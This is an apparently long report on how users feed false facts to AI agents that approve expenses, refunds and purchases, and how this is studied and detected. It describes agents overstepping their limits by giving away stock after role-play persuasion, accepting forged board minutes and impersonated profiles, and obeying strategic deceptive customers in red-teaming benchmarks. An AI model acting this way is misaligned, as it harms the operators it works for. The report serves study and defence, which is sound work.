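# False Data Fed to AI Systems by Their Users: How It Steers Business Decisions, and How It Is Detected and Logged

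## What it means to feed an AI system false data

False-data manipulation means deliberately giving an AI system false information to get the output one wants. It matters most where companies use language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write it) to approve expenses, grant refunds, screen job applicants or assess insurance claims. In all of these uses, the person who gains from the decision also supplies most of the information behind it. Some of these people lie, as people did to clerks and claims adjusters long before the work was automated.

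In this report, the user is whoever supplies the input and gains from the output. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and bears the loss from a wrong decision. A claim is a single statement of fact, whether the user types it or it appears in a document. A submission is a bundle of claims, so what an office calls "an expense claim" is a submission here.

### One dinner, step by step

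An employee asks their company to reimburse $240 for a client dinner that never took place, claiming to have paid with their own card. The company's assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools, and one of its tools orders payments. It approves requests of up to $500 on its own and sends larger ones to a manager. The policy, the operator's written rules on what the assistant may grant and to whom, allows client meals with a receipt.

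| Step | What happens to the dinner | Who controls the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload | The employee attaches an image of a receipt and types "dinner with client, four people" | The employee |
| Text extraction | Software turns the image into fields: restaurant, date, $240 | The operator or its software vendor |
| Context | The operator's software joins the fields, the typed note and the policy into the text the model will work from | The operator, though the employee wrote part of the text |
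| Model | The model compares the submission with the policy and produces an answer | The developer that trained it and the operator that wrote its instructions |
| Decision | Ordinary code confirms that $240 is under $500 and accepts the "approve" | The operator |
| Payment | Payroll adds $240 to the next salary run | The operator |
| Log | The system stores the submission, the answer and the time | The operator |

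The employee has full control of only the first row, but every later step works on a copy of what they uploaded. The company therefore loses $240 even if the extraction software reads the receipt and the model applies the policy without error. The log accurately records the approval, although the dinner never took place.

An employee submits the $240 as part of a picture, but text extraction turns it into a field reading "amount: 240.00", in the same form as a figure from the company's own ledger. Unless the operator's software records where each field came from, neither the model nor a later investigator can tell the two apart.

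Real systems can have faults that make lying easier. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* uses a guide from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance) to describe an expense agent much like this one. In one scenario, the agent approves a receipt on one submission and flags the same receipt on another, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. In another, a workflow flaw lets the agent skip validation and go straight from gathering data to approval. These are plausible scenarios, not reports of incidents, and the false dinner can get through without either fault.

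### Who lies, and what they risk

An employee who claims expenses for a dinner that never happened gains a small sum, though they can do it again next month. The risk is large by comparison, because they can lose their job and the employer already has their name, address and bank details.

Customers are in nearly the opposite position. Someone who falsely reports that a parcel never came can keep the goods and get a refund, and often risks no more than a refused refund or a closed account. Customers may not even need a document, as journalists showed when they talked an AI-run vending machine in their newsroom into giving away its stock.

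An applicant can gain years of salary, or a loan, by giving false data. Someone who invents a degree loses little if the operator spots it at screening, since they would not have got the job without it, but they lose a good deal more if someone finds out after they are hired.

Suppliers can bill for goods they never delivered, or deliver less than they bill for. They risk losing the contract and being sued, but the sums are bigger and they can spread them over many invoices. In a training case from the IIA, the professional body of internal auditors, a supplier submits 13 invoices totalling $127,400. Each is for between $9,500 and $9,950, just under the $10,000 limit for automatic approval, with descriptions such as "operational supplies". This scheme would work without a language model. Anyone who knows the limit can work out roughly how much to ask for, and the employee with the $240 dinner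 has the same advantage. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) presents a security training platform on which language models handle vendor onboarding, invoices and fraud detection, and players try to subvert them.

### Three kinds of claim

The $240 submission contains several claims: that a restaurant charged this amount, that the employee was there on Thursday, that a client came along, and that the meal helped the business. Catching a lie would take very different efforts for each claim.

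The operator can check some claims against its own records. The leave system, for instance, shows whether the employee was on holiday that Thursday. Checking other claims requires a third party, such as the restaurant or the bank that issued the card. Some claims are impossible to check because the only record is the user's own account.

| User | The operator can check | A third party can confirm | Nobody can check |
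| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | They were not on leave that day | The restaurant charged $240 | The dinner improved relations with the client |
| Customer | They ordered and paid for the coat | The courier delivered it | The coat felt cheaper than it looked |
| Applicant | They once worked for the operator | A university awarded the degree | They mean to stay for five years |
| Supplier | The warehouse received the goods | A subcontractor did the work | The consultant spent the weekend thinking about the problem |

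Checking the first two kinds requires an independent record, meaning one that covers the same fact and that the user cannot alter. A record in the company's systems is not necessarily independent. The employee's work calendar may show "dinner with client" on Thursday, but the employee wrote that entry. A phone call to the restaurant is not an independent check either if the caller takes the number from the receipt being checked.

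False data can also move from one kind to another. If the company issues its own payment cards, the $240 charge moves from the second kind to the first, because the operator's records now include the card transactions. Users can also move false data in the other direction. Suppose the employee really does have a $240 dinner with an old friend who happens to work for a client. The card record matches, the restaurant confirms the booking, and the client's employee was at the table. Only the business purpose is false, and no record will contradict it.

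### Near neighbours

Several other problems look similar from the outside, since in each of them an AI system produces a bad answer after somebody gives it bad material. In the expense setting they come apart like this:

- False-data manipulation: the employee submits a receipt for a dinner that never took place.
- Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in input so that the model obeys them: the receipt image carries faint text telling the model to approve whatever it is looking at.
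- Jailbreaking, or talking a model out of limits that its developer trained into it: the employee sets up a role-play in which the assistant writes a fake doctor's note that it would otherwise refuse to write.
- Poisoning of training data: someone with access to the operator's training files marks a batch of false dinners as genuine, and the next version of the model learns to pass them.
- Honest error: the employee types $240 for a dinner that cost $204.

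A useful test for false data is whether the answer would be right if everything the user stated were true. The invented dinner meets this test, because the company would owe the employee $240 if the dinner had happened. An instruction to approve, written in faint text, is illegitimate whether or not the dinner happened. The same is true of the hidden instructions that Microsoft found 31 companies using to make AI assistants remember those companies as trusted sources.

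The test also helps with less clear cases. "The finance director has already approved this" affects the model almost as an instruction would, but it belongs with false data because it is a statement of fact and, if it were true, the assistant might be right to act on it. False statements about the rules are harder to classify. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to AI agents, includes a scenario in which an attacker plants incorrect refund policies in memory shared by several customer-service agents. Each planted policy is a false fact, but it governs other people's refunds as though it were an instruction from the operator. OWASP classifies this as memory poisoning, which seems reasonable.

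An honest error passes the test just as a lie does, and the two are indistinguishable in the system. They differ in what the employee knew, which matters a great deal when the operator decides how to respond.

### Why separating instructions from data does not help

Much of the work on prompt injection tries to make up for the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in language models. In a database, a programmer can use a parameterized query to keep commands and values apart, so that nothing a customer types into a form will run as a command. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that language models have no clean equivalent, because the operator's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents all arrive in a single stream. Developers therefore try to mark off the untrusted parts. Microsoft lists "content separation", which means telling user instructions apart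 from external content, among the protections in its own assistant.

If this worked flawlessly, the model would treat every word on the receipt as data and never follow an instruction it found there. The $240 dinner would still go through, because the receipt contains no instructions, only a restaurant, a date and an amount, which the model uses as the operator intended. Databases have separated data from instructions for decades, and that separation doesn't prevent people from entering a false address in a form.

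The operator also cannot tell the model to disregard whatever users supply. The assistant has to know what the employee spent to decide whether to reimburse it, and honest employees supply that fact through the same upload page. Separation does record whether each figure came from the user or the ledger. The operator needs that record to decide which claims to check, but it is not evidence that any of them is true.

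### Where the standard lists put the problem

The most official classification of attacks on AI systems is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the US standards institute. It describes the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. For predictive systems, which classify or score things, the closest class to feeding false data is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input slightly to change the prediction. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make a car's software classify it as a speed limit sign. The dinner example differs from evasion because the model reads the receipt correctly, but the receipt is untrue.

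For generative systems such as language models, the NIST index of attacks on integrity has entries for prompt injection, several kinds of poisoning and "misaligned outputs". No entry's name suggests false facts from a user. The NIST report also leaves out failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. The mistyped $204 dinner is therefore out of scope, but an employee who lies for money is surely an adversary.

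OWASP's *Input threats* defines evasion as crafting input to mislead a system "into performing its task incorrectly", and gives failed fraud detection as a possible effect. It contrasts this with prompt injection, where the attacker supplies instructions instead of data. Read loosely, the definition of evasion covers the false dinner receipt, but the specific countermeasures don't fit it. They include looking for statistical oddities in the input, distorting the input to see whether the answer changes, and training the model on altered examples. These are all designed for an attacker who starts from an input the model handles correctly and changes it slightly. A false receipt for $240 need not be odd, since a true one could contain the same words and numbers. OWASP also recommends monitoring and limits on how often each user can submit, which are still of some use against a person who tries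 many versions.

The best-known of these documents is OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models, updated in August 2026. Two of its entries are relevant to the problem. Excessive agency, now third, covers systems that can do too much damage when a model's output is wrong, whatever the cause. The remedies are narrower permissions and, in Respan's summary, a fixed rule engine that rechecks each sensitive action just before it happens. In the dinner example, such an engine would compare $240 with $500 and let it through. Misinformation, now seventh, covers false or unsupported output that is credible enough for someone to act on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists hallucination (a model making things up), ambiguous prompts and biased data among the causes. It does not list lying users, but one of the recommended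 fixes, verifying claims before acting, applies to the dinner better than the entry's definition does.

In the 2026 ranking, a quarter of the weight came from a collection of 7,714 incidents, drawn from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and the rest came from a vote by practitioners. A false expense claim for a dinner would rarely get into such a collection if it was approved, because nobody at the company would know there had been an incident.

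A separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), includes two related risks: memory and context poisoning, and cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated pipelines. Both concern the effects of false data that persists or spreads, whereas the harm in the dinner example comes from a single decision.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* identifies nine threats to an automated system for reimbursing employees' expenses, but none of them is an employee simply submitting a tidy receipt for a dinner that didn't happen, which is probably the first thing an expenses clerk would worry about. In one of the nine, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent transactions until the agent, which adapts to what it has seen, accepts them as normal. In others, a malformed invoice makes the agent email customer records to an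 outsider, or thousands of trivial approval requests wear down the human reviewers until they approve a large fraud.

Security specialists probably leave this kind of lie to auditors and fraud examiners because it exploits nothing specific to machine learning and would also work on the clerk. That division of labour is sensible as long as someone does the auditing. An operator can work through every entry on the security lists without asking whether its assistant can check that a dinner took place.

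The general advice in this literature still applies. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition of the Top 10, Steve Wilson, who founded the project, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can do. The $500 limit is one such control. It caps what the employee can take with one lie, but someone who invents a $240 dinner every month stays under the limit and collects $2,880 a year.

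## Why a language model works from the facts it is given

A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, predicting each from the text in its context. It first learns to do this on ordinary documents, where earlier figures are a good guide to later ones. If an invoice opens with $240 of catering, a prediction of the total that ignores the $240 will usually be wrong. Developers then train the model on examples and ratings of helpful answers, and a helpful answer to "can I claim this dinner?" uses the price the user gives. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that such training favours following the input and satisfying the user, but not necessarily watching for the user's incentives.

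The model also has little other information to work from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models as training material, with a cutoff in June 2026. Anthropic's crawler does not access pages that require a password or sign-in, which is where most companies keep their leave calendars, card transactions and expense ledgers. A dinner in November would also fall after the cutoff. The model therefore cannot know from its training whether four people ate there on Thursday, though it may have a fair idea of what dinner for four costs.

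People take premises on trust too. In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis described how listeners normally accept a fact that a remark presupposes, a process philosophers call accommodation. If a colleague says they have to leave early to pick up their sister, nobody asks for proof that the sister exists. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes conversation as resting on a common ground, a stock of shared facts that each remark adds to. An expenses clerk who hears about "Thursday's client dinner" adds the dinner to that stock, but may also remember that the employee was in Lisbon all week and so have reason to doubt it.

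### The invented $3

A model is more likely to accept an unsupported fact if it can use that fact in a calculation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) showed this with word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic exercises. Each question asked for something that nobody could work out from the problem alone, and came with an invented premise. The premise was either usable in a calculation, such as a price, or unusable, such as a birthplace. It concerned either a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentioned. Madiraju tested 150 items in each of these four combinations on four models with roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

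One problem gives a count of 14 things but no price. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information, so the total in dollars was impossible to determine. When the premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42, without mentioning that the original problem gave no price. The count came from the problem and the multiplication was correct, so the only unsupported part of the $42 was the price the questioner made up. If the questioner had written $5, the model would presumably have answered $70.

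The table shows how often each model flagged the question as unanswerable and how often it answered anyway. A response could do both or neither.

| Model | Person in the problem | Flagged, unusable premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, unusable premise | Answered, usable premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Yes | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No | 87% | 64% | 29% | 51% |
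| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 69% | 55% | 28% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 91% | 79% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-26B | No | 92% | 84% | 23% | 39% |

Flagging fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the premise was usable, and answering rose by 9 to 37. All 16 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it remained in all of them.

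Madiraju also compared asking a model for a missing fact with stating that fact in the question. When asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model answers that the passage does not give the number. When told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asked for the total population, it computes 4,800. On passages like this one, the smallest model flagged 95% of the missing facts when asked for them and 53% when they were stated in the question. The two Qwen models flagged nearly all of them either way, so the passages could not show whether the wording affected those models. On arithmetic problems, all three models flagged fewer missing facts when the question stated them.

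Some responses introduced the invented figure with the words "The passage states". An expense assistant could likewise attribute an employee's figure to the ledger, which should worry an operator who later relies on the model's written reasons.

The invented price was impossible to check. In another test, Madiraju gave the smallest model a worked solution with one intermediate number either deleted or replaced with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the problem. The model still reached the right answer 98% of the time when a number late in the solution was missing, but only 35% of the time when a number in the same place was wrong. Across all positions, it flagged the error in only about a third of cases.

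A second model assigned to review the first can miss most such errors. When Madiraju used the 26-billion-parameter model as a judge, it rejected 29% of solutions that contained an invented supporting fact and only 2% of sound ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. One of the smaller judges accepted nearly every solution.

To make the smallest model more careful, Madiraju instructed it to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding, but it did worse. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly labelled REJECT fell from 30% to 5%. This result comes from one prompt on one very small model, so a better prompt or model may well avoid the problem.

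The more serious objection, which Madiraju concedes, is that computing $42 may not be a mistake. Nothing in the main experiment told the models to reject premises in the question, and "if the price is $3, the total is $42" is sound reasoning. The premises were also unsupported rather than demonstrably false. This is a good defence of the model, but it doesn't help the operator. In the dinner example, the assistant reasons that if the employee spent $240 on a client, the company owes them $240. Ordinary code then reads "approve" and orders the payment without checking whether the employee spent the money.

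### When the model has reason to know better

The models had not learned a price in training that they could compare with the $3. Earlier research studied knowledge conflicts, where the context contradicts something the model learned in training. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulated these conflicts by identifying what a model had learned and then writing evidence against it. Models followed the new evidence when it was coherent and convincing. When the context contained evidence on both sides, they tended to stay with what they had learned, which *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes as confirmation bias.

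*Task Matters* (2025) found that, on questions that called only for trained knowledge, models relied on that knowledge more often when the supplied passage was less plausible. A model might therefore rely less on a receipt showing $24,000 for a dinner for four. If the receipt showed $240, nothing the model learned in training would conflict with it.

Other research has explained the acceptance of false claims as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user believes even when it is wrong. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers and on automated ratings that imitate those people. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both kinds of rating favour answers that agree with the user, so training on them can produce sycophancy. On this account, the assistant approves the dinner because agreement was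 rated highly in training.

Flattery now seems to be only part of the reason models accept users' false claims. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied the source of the endorsement. The models often followed the claim when it came from the user, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source such as an expert or a reference work. If the user backed one wrong answer and a trustworthy source backed another, the models more often sided with the source. Telling the models that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see their answers made little difference, whereas a model that was merely trying to please the user should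 have answered differently.

They also found that a false answer from a lookup tool the model had called was among the most influential sources, but most models were swayed nearly as much when the user only reported that the tool had returned that answer. In an expense system, an employee who has no card statement may therefore get much of the benefit of one by typing "the card statement shows $240".

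A good clerk would also consider who gains from the claim. Language models can do this when the situation is simple. Wu and colleagues gave them short scenarios in which people with different motives recommended products, and most models' judgements had correlations above 0.9 with those of human participants. Models built to reason at length did less well, at 0.64 to 0.87. When the researchers used transcripts of 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube, the correlation with what a rational listener would infer fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speakers' intentions and incentives improved the result substantially. Most of the models tested are now old, but an operator can easily try a similar prompt, which could point out that the person submitting the receipt receives the money.

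A newer model can be less wary than an older one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than its earlier Opus 5. An example of such a claim is "The finance director has already approved this."

### Details planted in clinical notes

The closest large-scale tests of a single false fact among many true ones come from medicine. In *Multi-Model Assurance Analysis*, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, which physicians validated, and put one invented detail in each, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models produced 5,400 outputs from these cases under three conditions. With no special instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of outputs, depending on the model. A warning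 in the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Respan reports a 2026 follow-up in which the newer GPT-5 had a rate of 65% on the same test without the warning, worse than GPT-4o.

In a larger study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, researchers planted false recommendations in real hospital discharge notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note altered to advise patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), which covers tests of 20 models, reports that they accepted health myths from social media less often. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*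 reports that models accepted false information about 32% of the time overall and almost 47% of the time when it was in discharge notes.

Nobody in these studies was lying for money, and passing on bad advice differs from approving a payment. But the effect of format probably carries over, because a receipt looks like it came from a restaurant's till, just as a discharge note looks like it was written by a professional.

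### Whether training can remove the habit

Some of this looks like an ordinary defect that developers can fix. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with questions built on false premises, such as ones about things that do not exist. The model made up an answer 69.1% of the time, at least 42 percentage points more often than comparable small models, so a small model need not fail this often. Results from Anthropic's own false-premise test, reproduced in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, also point to progress. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7% of the false premises, Opus 4.6 76.0% and Mythos Preview 80.0%.

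In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson makes the opposite complaint, that models already question too much. According to Larson, they keep returning to whether a diagnosis is certain after the user has moved on to its implications. An assistant that treated every expense submission this way would be of little use, since nearly everything it needs to know comes from the user.

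Training models to resist false claims has often made them reject true ones too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) examined models that had learned from examples to resist users' false suggestions. When a user offered a correct answer to replace their wrong one, these models accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back without evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, this made Llama 3.1 give way 32.9 percentage points less often, but also made it about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. Training models both to resist unsupported pushback and to accept evidence reduced this conflict but did not remove it.

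The same trade-off appears in the strongest models. Shapira and colleagues mixed right and wrong suggestions and found that Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%, so Opus 5's resistance to users is weak evidence of good judgement. In two small open models, the researchers then set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models deferred less to users but also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when those sources were right, so the two behaviours seem to share some internal mechanisms.

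One result nearly avoids the trade-off. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a method that checks the model's reasoning, using 500 arithmetic problems with hints. The model followed none of the wrong hints and accepted 88% of the right ones. Rejecting the other 12% did little harm because the model solved those problems from scratch, which took some extra computing.

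The expense assistant has no such fallback. GPT-5.1 can redo a sum, and a model with enough medical knowledge can recognise an invented disease, but no model can work out by reasoning alone whether an employee went to a dinner. Suppose two employees submit receipts with the same restaurant, date and amount, and the same typed note, but only one of them went. If the context is otherwise the same, the model is equally likely to approve each claim, however its developer trained it. If a company received 98 honest claims of this kind and 2 false ones, and trained the model to refuse 30% of them, the model would refuse an average of about 29 honest claims and 0.6 false ones.

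Many lies are less tidy than that, and better training should help a model notice a total that doesn't add up or a date that contradicts the typed note. Such progress needs tests that count both missed falsehoods and false alarms. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) does this for laboratory data by pairing each altered version with a verified original, so that a model that criticises everything gets no credit for catching the planted mistake. If a receipt has no internal faults, a model can't tell whether it is genuine just by being more suspicious. It can still report that only the employee's word supports the $240, or look up a record before it acts.

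## False claims made in conversation

Unlike a form, which gives one answer to a false amount, a conversation lets a user who is refused try a better story, claim someone's authority or ask again, and the agent has to respond each time. In the best-known demonstration, in late 2025, journalists did this with an AI-run vending machine.

### The newsroom vending machine

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already tried an AI-run vending machine in its own offices and wanted to test one with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the machine in the newspaper's office, a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen but no sensors or door locks. An agent called Claudius, a customised version of Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in Slack, a workplace chat application. It started with $1,000 and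 instructions to generate profits. Joanna Stern, the story's reporter, filled the machine and logged its contents. Andon Labs, a start-up that has AI agents run real businesses, built the hardware and software.

The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Stern had to approve its purchases. While only a handful of colleagues were in the chat, Claudius kept to the rules and refused to order a PlayStation "under any conditions". The newspaper then let nearly 70 journalists into the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of a Moscow university. Claudius responded by announcing that everything would be free for two hours.

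Claudius was going to charge again afterwards, but Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, accused it of breaking a nonexistent company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may be why its headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. Stern presumably approved these purchases, so human approval was a weak safeguard in a newsroom that was enjoying the experiment.

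After a week, Anthropic brought in a second version, which ran on the newer Sonnet 4.5 and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. A separate agent called Seymour Cash supervised it as chief executive. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices.

Long then produced a PDF "proving" that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's employees. She also forged minutes of a board meeting that listed people from the chat as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended all for-profit vending and Seymour's power to approve things.

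Neither agent believed this at first. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes "appear to be fabricated" and called them a fraud attempt. Seymour replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record, and that Claudius should follow no instructions from the supposed board until then. The two agents kept discussing the matter, and Seymour eventually accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

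### Why the supervisor gave in

Seymour's planned check would have been weak even if Seymour had stuck to the plan. The four colleagues were customers in the same chat, and one was named Rob, presumably the same Rob who had made up the compliance rule. Seymour also seems to have taken their names from the forged minutes, so it would have been relying on the suspect document to choose who could verify it. Andon Labs had set up the business and could have told Seymour whether it had a board.

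Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to The Wall Street Journal that Claudius's context might have filled up with instructions, chats and history, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals and limits. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, said this version of Claude also had fewer guardrails than the public one.

A full context could plausibly explain some of the chaos, since an instruction to make a profit can get lost in a long chat with 70 people. It explains the boardroom coup less well, because the agents had just called the minutes a fabrication, and that warning should have been among the most recent things in their context. A simple test would be to show the same minutes to fresh copies of both agents, with the same instructions and no chat history.

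In *Project Vend* (2025), its own report on the wider experiment, Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Seymour and Claudius also ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, so a supervisor of this kind adds little independent judgment.

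### What changed in other versions

The machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office had similar problems in its first phase, which also used Sonnet 3.7. Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and others then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. Anthropic reports that Claudius gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and said it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

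For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and payment links let Claudius collect money before placing an order. New instructions required it to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic states that it added no defences specifically against manipulation.

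The supervising agent, which acted as chief executive, had mixed results. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it started, but it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the agent's supervision.

False statements still worked on Claudius. When staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had proposed it, and Claudius announced that Mihir, a human, was now the elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour.

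Andon Labs had seven such machines by August 2025, in the offices of AI companies and their neighbours, and people tried to fool most of them several times a day. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how customers created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convinced the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The software gave the agent only the user's name, so the agent could not tell the copy from the original. An account number that users could not change would have exposed the copy. Nobody got a cheap MacBook, because a person still had to make the final purchase. Human review also stopped an email to MIT that an agent had drafted for a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million.

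By mid-2026 there were signs of improvement. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Vendo, a later Andon Labs agent that about 25 staff at Fortune magazine tried to break. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, which named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. But the staff had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, and Andon Labs' chief executive concluded from the refusal that illegal goods are hard to get from an AI. If the letter was for something of that sort, Vendo could have refused without detecting that the letter was fake. A fake letter requesting legal goods, such as 30 extra phone chargers, would have better tested whether Vendo could detect a false claim.

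### Lies planned around an airline's rules

These stories show that agents can fall for false claims, but not how often. To measure that, researchers use simulated customers, which can repeat the same lie under controlled conditions. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built a dishonest customer called CRAFT from several language models. One model identifies the company rules that block a request. Another plans a story to get around those rules, often based on a false premise. A third lists true facts the customer should not mention, and a fourth holds the conversation and adjusts to the agent's replies.

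Suppose a passenger wants to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy does not allow them to cancel. CRAFT might have the passenger claim to be ill and to have bought insurance, without mentioning that the ticket was the cheapest kind or that they are cancelling because their plans changed. This is false-data manipulation in its plainest form, because cancelling would be right if the passenger really had insurance. The airline could presumably check its own sales records to see whether they bought it.

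The researchers adapted τ-bench, an existing test of customer service agents, into τ-break. To find suitable airline tasks, they ran an agent that ignored the policy and compared its actions with the permitted ones. This left 20 of 50 scenarios in which the customer wanted something forbidden. They also created 30 retail scenarios by adding a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before doing anything sensitive. Each scenario ran four times, and an attack was counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

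The table shows the airline results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both customer and agent.

| Simulated customer | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35.0% |
| Asks without any strategy | 42.5% |
| Keeps insisting | 47.5% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 47.5% |
| Makes emotional appeals | 50.0% |
| CRAFT | 70.0% |
| CRAFT without the analysis of the rules | 55.0% |
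| CRAFT without the planned story | 46.6% |
| CRAFT without the list of facts to withhold | 67.5% |

CRAFT succeeded in 56 of 80 attempts, compared with 34 for a customer with no strategy. GPT-4o often broke the airline's rules even for someone who merely asked. Leaving out the part that withholds facts reduced the successes by only two, although Nakash and colleagues describe withholding them as important. Planning the story made much more difference.

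CRAFT's success rate varied widely across other models of that generation. With GPT-4o still playing the customer, it succeeded 80.0% of the time against Qwen2.5 and 53.8% against DeepSeek-V3. A customer with no strategy succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 almost as often as CRAFT did.

The retail results were far better for the operator. A single attempt by CRAFT succeeded 2.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 31.7% of the time against Qwen2.5. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the better results is the kind of rule involved. When an airline rule allows cancellation with insurance, a user can falsely claim to have insurance. The retail rule required the agent to use a verification tool, and a user cannot make the tool return a match just by telling the agent a convincing story.

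All the models in this study are now old. The attacker also had the complete policy, which is realistic when an airline publishes its conditions or an employee can read the expenses policy on the company's intranet. Otherwise, an outside customer would often have to guess what the policy says.

### A customer who cannot see the rules

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as a retailer's agent, with 33 tools and a written policy that explicitly forbids what the customer is after. The simulated customer, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, sees neither the policy nor the tools. It has a personality, a plausible story and a list of tactics to try as the agent resists. These include urgency, claims of authority, and claims that another agent has already approved the request or that the company's records are out of date.

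In one of the 17 families of scenarios, the customer tries to get a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address, without the approval the policy requires. In a matching honest task, the customer asks for the refund on a gift card already in their account, which the policy allows.

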